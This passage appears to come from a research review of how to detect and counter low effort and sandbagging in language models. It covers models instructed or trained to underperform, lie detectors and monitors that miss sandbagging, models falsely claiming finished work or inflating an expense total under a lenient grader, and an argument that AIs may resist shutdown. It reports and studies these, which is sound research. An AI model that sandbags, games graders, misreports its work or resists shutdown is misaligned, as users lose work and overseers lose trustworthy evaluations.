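Instructing the model to underperform lowered H from 0.972 to 0.681. The model chose E for 51.2 percent of questions in the original answer order and 49.9 percent after rotation, even though rotation had put different answers at E. Its accuracy was 72.1 percent when the right answer was at E and 4.3 percent when it was at A. With honest instructions, its accuracy had averaged 38 percent.

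The evidence comes from one small model, and a stricter test in the same study was inconclusive because the model kept the same letter on only 37.3 percent of individual questions. Cacioli also notes that the false-alarm rate is unknown, since other kinds of pressure might make a model favor a letter. A model that guesses to save effort might also pick E every time, but its score would move toward chance, not below it. A below-chance score is therefore better evidence of intent, though it is rare.

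### Mistakes in the wrong places

A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an unusual pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this idea to build a test, in which they told models to behave as cautiously as possible on a safety benchmark. Some models did so throughout, and others only on one kind of harm or after a trigger phrase. The researchers set the test to flag 10 percent of ordinary models.

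The test flagged between 80 and 100 percent of the runs in which a model changed its behavior selectively, depending on the wording. It flagged only 35 percent of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because these looked like runs from a generally stricter model. Comparing the model with its own earlier results identified 84 percent of these consistently cautious runs.

These models were refusing too much rather than doing poor work, so the figures may not hold for effort. The reasoning could still apply, because a model that put less effort into dull questions would fail some easy ones and show an unusual pattern of results. However, a model with uneven skills would also show an unusual pattern.

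Another approach is to ask the same question in several wordings. According to *Same Question, Different Lies*, a model that doesn't know the answer is confused in the same way each time, while one that feigns ignorance has to decide each time how to appear weak, so its answers are inconsistent. The paper's lay summary compares this to an employee who underperforms to avoid getting more work. Carelessness could also make answers inconsistent, so a positive result would not establish the motive.

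Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that a consistency check of this kind caught 67 percent of sandbagging with a 5 percent false alarm rate. At those rates, most flags would be wrong if sandbagging is rare. Among 10,000 models of which 100 were sandbagging, the check would catch 67 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flagged model in eight would be sandbagging.

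In the same study, detectors trained on the text of honest and deceptive answers caught 89 percent of sandbagging when the answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2 percent when honest and sandbagged answers came from the same model. The detectors had learned to recognize differences between models rather than sandbagging. An evaluator testing for selective effort should likewise compare answers from the same model.

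### Training on correct answers

The 2025 auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute gave several detection methods a harder test. Taylor and colleagues split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to find the sandbaggers among them. Of the two models that sandbagged, Cedar did badly on many tests by imitating a weaker model, and Oak did badly only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

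The blue team spent up to 160 hours working on the models without training them and classified only one of the five correctly. It then got up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

The most useful method was to train a model on one correct solution, written by a stronger model, to a problem from the test. If the model already has the skill, one example may be enough to bring it out. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the blue team identified it as sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, whose score on the hacking challenges would have risen by about 35 points.

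The training always removed the sandbagging but was less reliable at detecting it. One harmless model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it. On tic-tac-toe, harmless models' scores rose to nearly 100 percent because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the example game. Even when a model was sandbagging, the gain from training could be a misleading measure of how much it had held back. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, far less than training did.

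If a model underperforms only on a narrow kind of task, the training examples have to come from that kind of task. Training Cedar on one test improved its results on most of the others, but training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking. An evaluator who suspects slacking on property listings therefore needs examples of well-sorted listings. Training on a single task can't account for ordinary learning, but training the model on equally good examples of both tasks in a pair and comparing the gains would.

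### Adding noise to the weights

Small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually make it perform worse. Tice and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a sandbagging model might improve, because noise can disrupt the underperformance while leaving much of the skill intact. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this test after the game, dividing the model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise.

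This ratio was typically about 2 for models that had only been told to sandbag. For Cedar and Oak, which had learned to sandbag through training, it averaged 1.09 on the tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. A model scoring 50 percent would rise to about 55 percent on a sandbagged task and 52 percent on a task where it performed well. That gap is too small to classify a single model, and taking the best of several noisy scores tends to push the ratio above 1 by chance.

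Noise might raise a score lowered by mild reluctance, but it might also raise one lowered by any other habit that training only weakly tied to the model's skills. The method also needs many runs at many noise levels, which takes a lot of compute when each run is a long task.

### Reading what the model writes

The blue team relied heavily on reading the models' answers with help from AI tools, and this mostly misled it. Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of the weaker model it imitated, and the team said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar." It also estimated a 95 percent chance that Yew, a harmless model, was sandbagging. Yew was an ordinary small model padded to look larger, and its mistakes seemed suspicious only because the team expected more of it.

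AI readers made similar errors. One considered a harmless model's score of 49.9 percent suspicious because it was almost exactly half. More generally, Lin and colleagues found that a monitoring model tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, whether or not they were deliberate.

Reasoning written before the answer can be more revealing, because a model may discuss its plan there. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to elicit such reasoning. A model gets harmless data-analysis questions and is told that models with high scores will lose much of their general skill, as well as their ability to sabotage research. The model is also told that it has already answered ten questions correctly, the most it can get right without losing these abilities. The setup tests whether a model that believes the claim is inclined to sandbag.

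A careful evaluator would count a wrong answer as sandbagging only if the model's reasoning shows intent and the model gets the same question right without the threat. This rule reduces false alarms but misses models that don't reveal intent in their reasoning. Cacioli reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that, 16 to 36 percent of the time, leading models could sandbag without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning.

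Asking the model directly is easy but unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B wrongly confessed on 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and a smaller Llama model did so on 6. Ordinary models from Google and OpenAI made no false confessions. In the auditing game, the sandbagging models didn't incriminate themselves more often than the harmless ones.

The main problem with selective effort is that a model can stop early without reasoning about it. Reasoning that never mentions stopping early is evidence against a deliberate plan, but it is little evidence that the model checked the list.

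### Probes that look for falsehoods

A probe on a model's activations can detect information that doesn't appear in the model's text. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues used probes trained to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave clearly higher scores for Cedar than for an ordinary model, even on questions Cedar answered correctly. However, they missed Oak and gave false alarms on double negatives in a harmless model. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results.

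Probes have since improved a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations labeled for false statements. They then tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no."

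The best probes reached 98.7 percent on one collection of scenarios and 98.0 percent on another, compared with 97.7 and 97.6 percent for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. Each figure is the chance that a random harmful step gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

Detectors don't always work as well on unfamiliar lies. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to recognize their own lies in some settings and tested them in others. The same measure fell from 95 percent on familiar kinds of lies to between 70 and 75 percent on new ones.

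A larger obstacle is that these probes detect statements the model believes are false, and low effort isn't a statement. A model that submits a half-sorted list hasn't said anything false. If it also claims that the whole list is in order, a probe might detect the false claim, provided the model registered that it stopped early. An evaluator could elicit such a claim by asking the model after each task whether it checked every item. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test this, and a model that never kept track of what it skipped could answer incorrectly without lying.

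### Would these methods catch ordinary slacking?

Most of these detectors have been validated only on models that researchers instructed or trained to do badly. This makes the detectors easy to check, because the researchers know the right answer. With Cedar, they could enter the password and see how well the model could perform. If a model has drifted into doing slightly worse work on property listings, there is no password to enter, and nobody knows how well it would have done at full effort.

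A shortfall caused by task preferences may also be much smaller. Taylor and colleagues required at least 10 points of hidden ability. In the reading test by Slama and colleagues, Model C's accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between the causes it ranked highest and lowest. Training on one example raised some harmless models' scores by 10 points, so an effect of one or two points would be indistinguishable from false alarms.

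Sandbagging is already harder to detect in models trained to do it than in models told to do it. The improvement from adding noise shrinks from about a doubling to 9 percent, and reading the answers worked much better in a practice game with simpler models than in the final game. An instruction to underperform is part of the prompt and can affect everything the model writes afterward, while a habit learned in training may leave fewer traces. Mild selective effort involves no intention to underperform that an evaluator could detect.

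Selective effort in an ordinary model could also be easier to detect than Cedar's sandbagging. The red team trained Cedar specifically to imitate a weaker model convincingly, and nothing would push an ordinary model to disguise its slacking so carefully. An evaluator can easily find half-finished lists by counting words, but it is harder to find out why they are half finished, and a detector built to find lies or plans won't help much with that.

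A better stand-in would be a model that learned to put in less effort without being told to. A researcher could train a model with strict checks on scientific titles and weak ones on property listings, until it scored a few points lower on the listings. The researcher could train another model with equal checks on both, and separately train it to prefer titles. If the matched-pair test missed the first model's shortfall, or indicated that preference caused it, the test's results on ordinary models would deserve little trust.

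Until someone runs such a test, the evaluator has to compare how a poor result changes under several conditions. The table shows the pattern each cause should produce when the tasks are equally difficult, equally long and checked in the same way. Several causes can operate at once, and most of these patterns are predicted, not established.

| Cause of the poor result | After a strong effort instruction | Link to the model's task preferences | When checks or consequences change | Other traces |
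|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Little improvement | None, unless the model prefers what it is good at | Little change | Similar errors in every wording, and scores no lower than guessing |
| Open refusal | May continue | Possibly more refusals on dispreferred tasks | More common when the request looks harmful | The model says that it has declined or stopped |
| Learned shortcut | Often improves, on preferred and dispreferred tasks alike | None | Less common when a check covers the skipped work | The result looks complete, with gaps where graders seldom look |
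| Effort lowered by preference | Improves more on dispreferred tasks | Effort follows the ranking, and moves when the ranking moves | The gap should be widest where checks are weak but some effort remains | Fewer steps and checks on dispreferred tasks, with no need for a false statement |
| Deliberate sandbagging | May not improve | Only if reluctance is the motive | Depends on what the model stands to gain from a low score | Sometimes scores below chance, a plan in the reasoning, or a jump after training on one correct answer |

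## What records of deployed models show

Task difficulty and effort settings aren't controlled in ordinary use, but users see far more work than any experiment covers. Some have complained about lazy models for years, and Nolan dates the first scattered complaints about ChatGPT to 2023. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its programming agent, Codex, sometimes claimed to have finished very difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to change code that didn't exist.

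### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The best-documented complaint came in April 2026 from Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. She wrote on GitHub that Claude Code "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks" (TechRadar, *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*). The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published the full analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Agent Hypervisor's blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* identifies the analyst as Ben Vanik. He had Claude Opus 4.6 go through his logs from January 30 to April 1, which contained 234,760 tool calls.

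| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The model also seems to have reasoned less. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning text in March, so benvanik estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 in blocks where both were available. The estimated median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 later in February.

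The analysis's most striking figure, 173 firings of a stop hook, is also one of its weakest. The hook was a script that made the model continue whenever its closing message contained a phrase such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue." All 173 firings came in the 17 days after March 8. The hook probably didn't exist before then, since benvanik added each phrase after a specific incident and had no need for the hook in the good period. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have been a fairer comparison. The five categories of violation also add up to 149, not 173.

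The table also has a small and unstable baseline. Based on its percentages, the baseline period had about 1,160 edits and the last period about 14,900. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week of the baseline to 6.3 in the second, when benvanik was still happy with the work.

The work also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system. In early March, he expanded to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. About a quarter of that month's requests came from agents that other agents had launched. If one agent reads a file and another edits it, the second could appear to be editing without knowing what the file contains.

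Some of the evidence is the model's own admissions, such as "That was lazy and wrong." The model made these admissions after the user had complained. A model trained to be agreeable will often accept a criticism whether or not it is true, so the admissions are weak evidence of why the work was poor.

The decline was probably real, since several measures moved together and the user had to step in far more often. But the analysis compares time periods rather than kinds of task, and a stable task preference can't explain why a model read fewer files in March than in February for the same sort of programming.

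### What Anthropic had changed

Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in late April. The company blamed three changes to the product and said that it never intentionally degrades its models. The table also includes adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason about each request. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the feature arrived with Opus 4.6 in early February (Fortune, 2026).

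| Date | Change | When Anthropic undid it | Overlap with the audited sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Adaptive thinking, with the release of Opus 4.6 | Not undone | Nearly the whole period |
| March 4 | Default effort setting lowered from high to medium | April 7 | The last four weeks |
| March 26 | A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | April 10 | The last week |
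| April 16 | An instruction to keep messages very short | April 20 | None |

The lower default effort setting is a good explanation for part of what happened in March. Anthropic had found that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it announced the change inside the product. Most users kept the new default, and some experienced the lower effort Anthropic had chosen for them as laziness.

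None of the three changes explains the drop in February, when the number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week. This was more than two weeks before the default changed. The instruction to be brief, which Nolan's article mentions as a cause of the laziness, came two weeks after the last session in the audit.

In the complaint, Laurenzo blamed hidden reasoning, but that explanation fits the dates no better. By benvanik's own estimate, the reasoning had shrunk by two-thirds before Claude Code hid any of it. According to TechRadar, Cherny replied that the setting that hides the reasoning affects only what users see.

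Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, and some direct evidence from another user's sessions suggests it was at fault. Cherny, who posts on the discussion site Hacker News as bcherny, read five transcripts from that user. Every request had used the high effort setting, but the model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made up details, such as a version number or a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One reader said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts kept getting poor results.

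This looks like selective effort, but nothing suggests that the model preferred the other turns. The made-up details were facts that needed looking up, and a model might wrongly treat such lookups as too easy to need thought. Five sessions picked by a dissatisfied user also can't show how common the problem was.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power for other models. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied this. The logs are inconclusive. After March 8, estimated reasoning length was lowest at 5 and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when demand may be high, but overall it was longer during working hours than outside them.

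Anthropic's experience shows that a moderate loss of effort is hard to detect, even with full access to the system. The company began investigating in early March, but at first neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. It had tested the instruction to be brief for weeks without seeing any harm. It found that the instruction caused a 3 percent drop on one evaluation only after running a broader set with individual lines of the prompt removed.

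### Shortcuts in Anthropic's system cards

System cards draw on training records and internal sessions that outsiders can't see. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes the card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. It covers 886 real sessions from everyday work at the company and describes six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A worker who weighed effort against reward would skip the most laborious checks first, so skipping easy ones looks more like overconfidence or habit than reluctance.

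The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports complaints about both too little and too much effort. Early testers outside Anthropic said that the model sometimes investigated too little or didn't fully carry out their instructions. They also said that it overthought and did worse at higher effort settings. Anthropic staff saw it recheck answers it had already verified.

In one training record, the model wrote in its reasoning "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" and submitted a program without running it. In another, it guessed the answer to a puzzle about a folded cube, then told the user that it had compared the diagonals on each face. But on programming tasks it frequently added fixes, tests and whole files that nobody had requested. In one case, a user asked only for an explanation, and the model found a bug, fixed it and wrote six new tests. This extra work is hard to reconcile with a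 general tendency to avoid work, though a model could still avoid particular kinds of it.

Anthropic looked for laziness and sandbagging in Opus 5 in several ways, each with its own blind spots.

| Search | Material | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from early users | Feedback from inside and outside the company | Outside users reported that it did less than they asked | Skipped work that nobody noticed |
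| Review of training | AI-written summaries of about 1.5 million attempts, with about 400 read in full | Skipped checks and invented results, among other shortcuts | Steps that a summary leaves out |
| Automated audit | About 3,200 simulated investigations, scored by another Claude model | More open about its bad or lazy behavior than earlier models | Low effort that the model openly admits |
| Monitoring of internal use | Staff sessions and some evaluations | No sandbagging | Low effort with no visible sign of a plan |
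| Check for sandbagging | 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities | No sign of sandbagging that affected the results | Sandbagging that leaves nothing odd in the transcript |

The audit's openness score measures whether the model told the user about poor work, so a model that stopped halfway and said so would score well. The good result is a real improvement for users, who can ask for the rest, but it doesn't show that the model did more work.

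A separate test of "lazy investigation" has a similar problem. The model had to find out why a computing job was failing, from confusing evidence that could lead it to take a healthy machine out of service. The correct decision was always to leave the machine alone, so a model that did nothing would get a perfect score. Opus 5 got every case right. But Anthropic points out that Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly.

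One case in the card comes closer to the economists' idea of shirking. A version of Opus 5 from earlier in training was auditing expenses and noticed that it would count one receipt twice. It planned to include both charges and add a note about the overlap. Anthropic was using a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. At that point the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care," although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The model then reported the inflated total without the note.

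If those descriptions are accurate, the model may have done ordinary office work differently because it expected weak checking. But the translations could be wrong, and Anthropic chose the case from transcripts it had already flagged as concerning. Anthropic didn't test whether the model would have added the note if it had expected a strict grader, or whether it would have preferred a different task.

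### The searches for sandbagging

Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Opus 5 in July or by Mythos 5.1 in September. For Opus 5, it also had a model grade 850 transcripts for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness. Tests related to chemical and biological weapons produced 500 of the transcripts, hacking tests produced 200, and tests of AI research produced 150. The grader gave 18 of the 850 transcripts a score above the lowest.

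In 16 of the 18 cases, the model found a way to get more points but didn't use it because it considered this gaming the test. That is sandbagging in the broad sense, but the extra points wouldn't have measured the skill being tested, so a low score of this kind doesn't hide anything dangerous. In the other two, the model left known limitations out of an answer or described one method and then used another.

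A clean result on 850 transcripts limits how common sandbagging could be, if the grader works. When a fraction p of transcripts involve sandbagging, the chance of seeing none among n independent ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model sandbags in a fraction p of transcripts, the chance of finding no cases in n transcripts falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, which is 0.35 percent for 850 transcripts. If the grader recognizes only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 0.7 percent. If it recognizes none, because the model fails convincingly and never mentions a plan, 850 clean transcripts set no limit on the rate. Transcripts from the same test are also not fully independent, which weakens the limit further.

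According to its card, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is a reason to worry that a grader could miss bad work. However, the card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had finished a task.

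The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 5 would undermine AI safety research. The model never did so unprompted. The testers then placed it partway through sessions in which it appeared to have already begun undermining the research. It actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1 percent), compared with 13.6 percent for Mythos 5. Opus 5 partly refused to help in 11.1 percent of cases, compared with 7.2 percent for Mythos 5 and 18.1 percent for Opus 4.7.

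When asked, all the models could reliably tell these tests from real use, so the Institute warns that they might behave differently outside a test.

These results are moderately good evidence against frequent, deliberate sandbagging in recent Claude models, but much weaker evidence about ordinary carelessness, which doesn't require planning.

### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said in the system card that it had added safeguards to deliberately limit the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Its stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic wrote that, unlike the safeguards for biology and hacking, these "will not be visible to the user."

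The limit worked outside the model's normal training. A classifier, a program that sorts requests by subject, checked requests for this kind of work. According to *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research group Forethought, the company could then weaken the answer by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or switching in slightly retrained weights. Forethought calls this deliberately triggered sandbagging and argues that the hidden limit plausibly contradicted the rule against hidden underperformance in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

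After a public outcry, Anthropic revised the safeguard and, on June 11, the system card. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 now hands such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and that users get a message when this happens. Users may still get worse results for work on language models than for other work, but they now know the reason.

The original version of the safeguard could have misled anyone testing for selective effort. Suppose an outside evaluator gave Fable 5 two equally hard programming jobs, one for training a language model and one for forecasting the weather. If the safeguard worked, the model would do worse on the first. If the model also tended to choose weather forecasting when offered both, the evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that this preference caused the difference in quality.

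The usual checks might not have corrected the mistake. Telling the model to try hard would not switch off the classifier. Rewriting the task without mentioning language models might restore the quality, but that could also improve the work of a model that disliked the subject. Researchers also use steering to shift a model's choices, so a hidden intervention could in principle change both the preference and the work. Anthropic could compare the model with and without the safeguard, but outsiders usually can't.

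Users knew about this limit because Anthropic disclosed it in a long technical document. Forethought points out that a company could apply such a change to a small group of users, reverse it quickly and never mention it. It proposes that companies promise not to use hidden interventions, and that they hold the whole deployed system to the standards they publish for the model. Outsiders would still struggle to verify such a promise.

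### Effort recorded without preferences

Records of deployed models show that effort varies with the product's settings, the amount of reasoning on each turn and sometimes the subject of the request. They rarely include what the model would have chosen to do instead, so they can't show whether any of this variation is related to preference.

When the kind of work is known, it is often work that models seem to like. The AMD audit concerned programming, which got high motivation ratings in the experiments on self-reports, and most of the unsupported answers in Opus 5's training were in mathematics. This is slight evidence against reluctance as the main cause of the failures. But people use agents heavily for programming, so they find most of the failures there.

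Anthropic collects task ratings from its models and monitors real sessions, but its system cards report the two separately. It could estimate where each session's work falls in the preference ranking and check whether models skip steps more often on low-ranked tasks. The comparison would need to account for task length and supervision, because people may be quicker to hand over long, dull jobs and slower to check them.

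The change to Claude Code's default effort setting offers a better test. Anthropic lowered the setting on March 4 for everyone who hadn't chosen one, and raised it again on April 7. If preference affects effort, reading and checking should have fallen more in March, and risen more in April, on less preferred tasks than on equally long and difficult tasks the model prefers. Comparing the two kinds of work before and after each date would remove most fixed differences in difficulty. Anthropic would have to exclude the sessions affected by the March 26 bug.

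## Whether rewards, choice of task or bargains could raise a model's effort

An employer with a reluctant clerk can offer more money, check the work more often, or give it to someone who likes it. Each remedy assumes something about the clerk. More money, for example, works only if the clerk wants it, believes the offer, and can do better work by trying harder. A language model may meet only some of these conditions.

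### Promised money

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. The tasks included adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying out distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times with each of five prompts.

| What the prompt said | Average accuracy |
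|---|---|
| Nothing about pay | 68.5% |
| There is no pay | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| You are a human participant, and there is no pay | 68.6% |
| You are a human participant, with $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

Each average covers 3,680 answers, so the true effect of the money is unlikely to be more than two or three percentage points. No group of models seems to have responded to the offer, either. For most combinations of model and task, the offer changed accuracy by no more than two answers in 20, and a model that improved on one task often got worse on another.

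Reasoning models vary the number of tokens they write before answering, and Zhou and Ackerman got better writing from all seven of their models by simply asking them to try hard. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that models have no "effort margin," on the grounds that the architecture fixes how much computation a model does and the wording of the prompt can't change it.

The eight tasks were also poorly suited to detecting effort. The models already scored 100 percent on addition. They averaged 27.2 percent on counting zeros, probably because of a known weakness at counting. The researchers also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and marked anything longer as wrong, so a model that responded to the money by thinking for longer could have lost points.

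The result still shows that mentioning 50 cents doesn't make these models more accurate on short puzzles, which fits the finding that preferred causes didn't improve their essays. But nobody paid the models, and they had no way to spend the money, so the experiment didn't test what a model would do for a payment it had good reason to expect.

### Tips and threats

Users have long shared tricks such as promising a chatbot a tip. Google's cofounder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them." Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested tips and threats on five models that are now outdated, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. They added one of eight remarks to 198 science and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times. The remarks included tips of a thousand and a trillion dollars, and threats to punch the model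 and to kick a puppy.

Five of 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on the science questions were statistically significant, and the differences were small. Ten were significant on the engineering questions. The largest gain was nearly 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, after a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. An email that threatened a shutdown sharply lowered the engineering scores of two Gemini models, because they replied to the email instead of answering the question.

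Accuracy on individual questions changed by as much as 36 points, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which remark would help with which question. There may be no pattern to find, because with only 25 attempts per question and thousands of comparisons, chance alone would produce some changes that large.

Newer work also finds that the effects depend on the model. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when the prompt was threatening, perhaps because the threat led it to reason for longer. If so, a higher effort setting would have the same effect without the threat. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, threatening to take money away worked better than promising money for every model except Llama 3, though the effects of motivating statements in general varied by model.

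Pressure can also encourage shortcuts. *Under Pressure* (2026) tried eight emotional wordings on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, with 20 runs for each. The table shows three of the wordings. The model could see only some of the tests used to check its work.

| Wording | Passed all visible tests | Passed all hidden tests | Used language typical of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
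| Approval | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Pressure | 8 | 5 | 11 |

The model passed the tests more often under pressure than with calm wording, but three of its eight successes on the visible tests failed the hidden ones. The approval wording did better on both sets of tests, without the language of shortcuts. The model is too small to be a good guide to leading models, and 20 runs per wording is a small sample. Still, the failures on hidden tests are a reason to keep some tests hidden when trying pressure on a stronger model.

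Companies often add lines such as "you are graded on accuracy" to their products' standing instructions. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that such lines appear to have no effect unless the incentive is also part of the task. The paper studied manipulation, not effort, but its advice to change a model's behavior through the reward signal or the structure of the task is relevant to both.

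### Checks that need no motive

Better checking can improve a model's work even if the model has no preferences. In training, a grader that detects missing words eliminates the habit of skipping them. In use, clearer grading can change how the model interprets the task. For example, the promise of partial credit led Qwen to start many more repairs. A check can also send bad work back, which helps even if the model doesn't know the check exists.

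Suppose a model completes 70 percent of the lists it sorts. A program accepts every complete list, catches some share c of the incomplete ones, and makes the model start those again from scratch. The share of accepted lists that are complete is then

0.7/(0.7 + 0.3(1 − c))

| Share of incomplete lists caught | Accepted lists that are complete | Average attempts per accepted list |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1.00 |
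| 50% | 82% | 1.18 |
| 80% | 92% | 1.32 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.43 |

The arithmetic is the same whether the model skips words because of dislike, habit or chance, but it assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. A model that leaves out the same awkward entry every time will never pass a perfect check, and a model that can guess what a weak check tests may do only that. Someone must also be able to write the check, which is easy for word lists and very hard for philosophy.

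### Letting a model decline

Giving a model a choice of task can improve the work only if the model does worse on tasks it would avoid and somebody else can do them better. Developers already allow a little choice, for other reasons. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end conversations in its consumer chat products, in rare and extreme cases of persistent abuse. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as an easy precaution in case models have welfare that matters morally. The option is for abusive conversations, so it isn't evidence of whether a model would sort lists better if it could turn some of them down.

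Two experiments come closer, because they gave a model a legitimate way out of a task. DeepSeek v4 Pro almost stopped cheating on an unfair programming puzzle when it could ask the user a question, and the Claude judges that Lynch and colleagues tested gave far fewer wrong labels when they could decline. In both experiments, the way out mostly replaced bad work with an honest question or a refusal, so the user still lacks the finished work but knows that it is missing.

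However, neither task was merely dull. If models could freely decline dull work, users might lose much of what they want models for. Letting one model choose from a queue doesn't solve this, because if it must eventually do all ten jobs, it can only move the word lists to the end.

### Sending the work to another model

Matching tasks to models by skill raises scores. The best single models in *Artificial Effort* averaged 82.5 percent over the eight tasks. Using the best model for each task, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro for counting zeros and GPT-5.2 for Sudoku, would have raised the average to 93.1 percent. The gain is somewhat inflated because Belotti and colleagues picked the best model for each task using the same runs that produced the scores.

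Routing by preference has to clear a higher bar. Say model A would score q_A on a task at full effort but loses r points through reluctance. Model B likes the task and would score q_B, but the switch itself costs s points, for instance because B hasn't seen the earlier files. Switching helps only if

r > (q_A − q_B) + s

Suppose A would score 90 at full effort, B would score 86, and switching from A to B lowers the score by 1 point. Switching then helps only if reluctance lowers A's score by more than 5 points.

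| Points A loses through reluctance | A's score | B's score after the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 89.4 | 85 | Keep A |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | Either |
| 8 | 82 | 85 | Switch to B |

The first row uses the gap that Slama and colleagues found for one model between the causes it ranked highest and lowest. No experiment has isolated the loss for disliked tasks, so the true r could be larger, or zero. Even in the last row, an instruction to try hard that recovered half of the lost points would bring A to 86, which is better than switching models. A manager who has already measured scores of 82 and 85 doesn't need to know why A is worse, so preferences would be useful only for predicting which model will do better on tasks nobody has scored yet.

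There also has to be a model that likes the work. Wang and colleagues found broadly similar preferences in all 20 of their models, so when one model avoids a task, the others often do too. Occupational tasks leave more room for specialization, because several pairs of models had unrelated or slightly opposed preferences about them. But the stronger models tended to agree with each other, and a user would be choosing among those for difficult work.

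### Paying a model for real

Several researchers propose bargaining with AI systems. They mostly have in mind future systems that have their own goals and can plan to achieve them, and they worry more about sabotage than careless work. But a bargain that stops deliberate sandbagging would also raise effort.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also worked on the choice experiments with Wang, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* for giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A company will want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and such an AI has reason to resist. Threats of punishment do little to deter it, because it already expects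 to be shut down.

In their view, a right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful, and it would help one side only at the other's expense. A right to make contracts would let both sides gain by trading things they value less for things they value more. For example, people might offer computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Contracts wouldn't make a peace treaty believable, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue, but a long run of small trades would make peace worth more to both sides than a fight.

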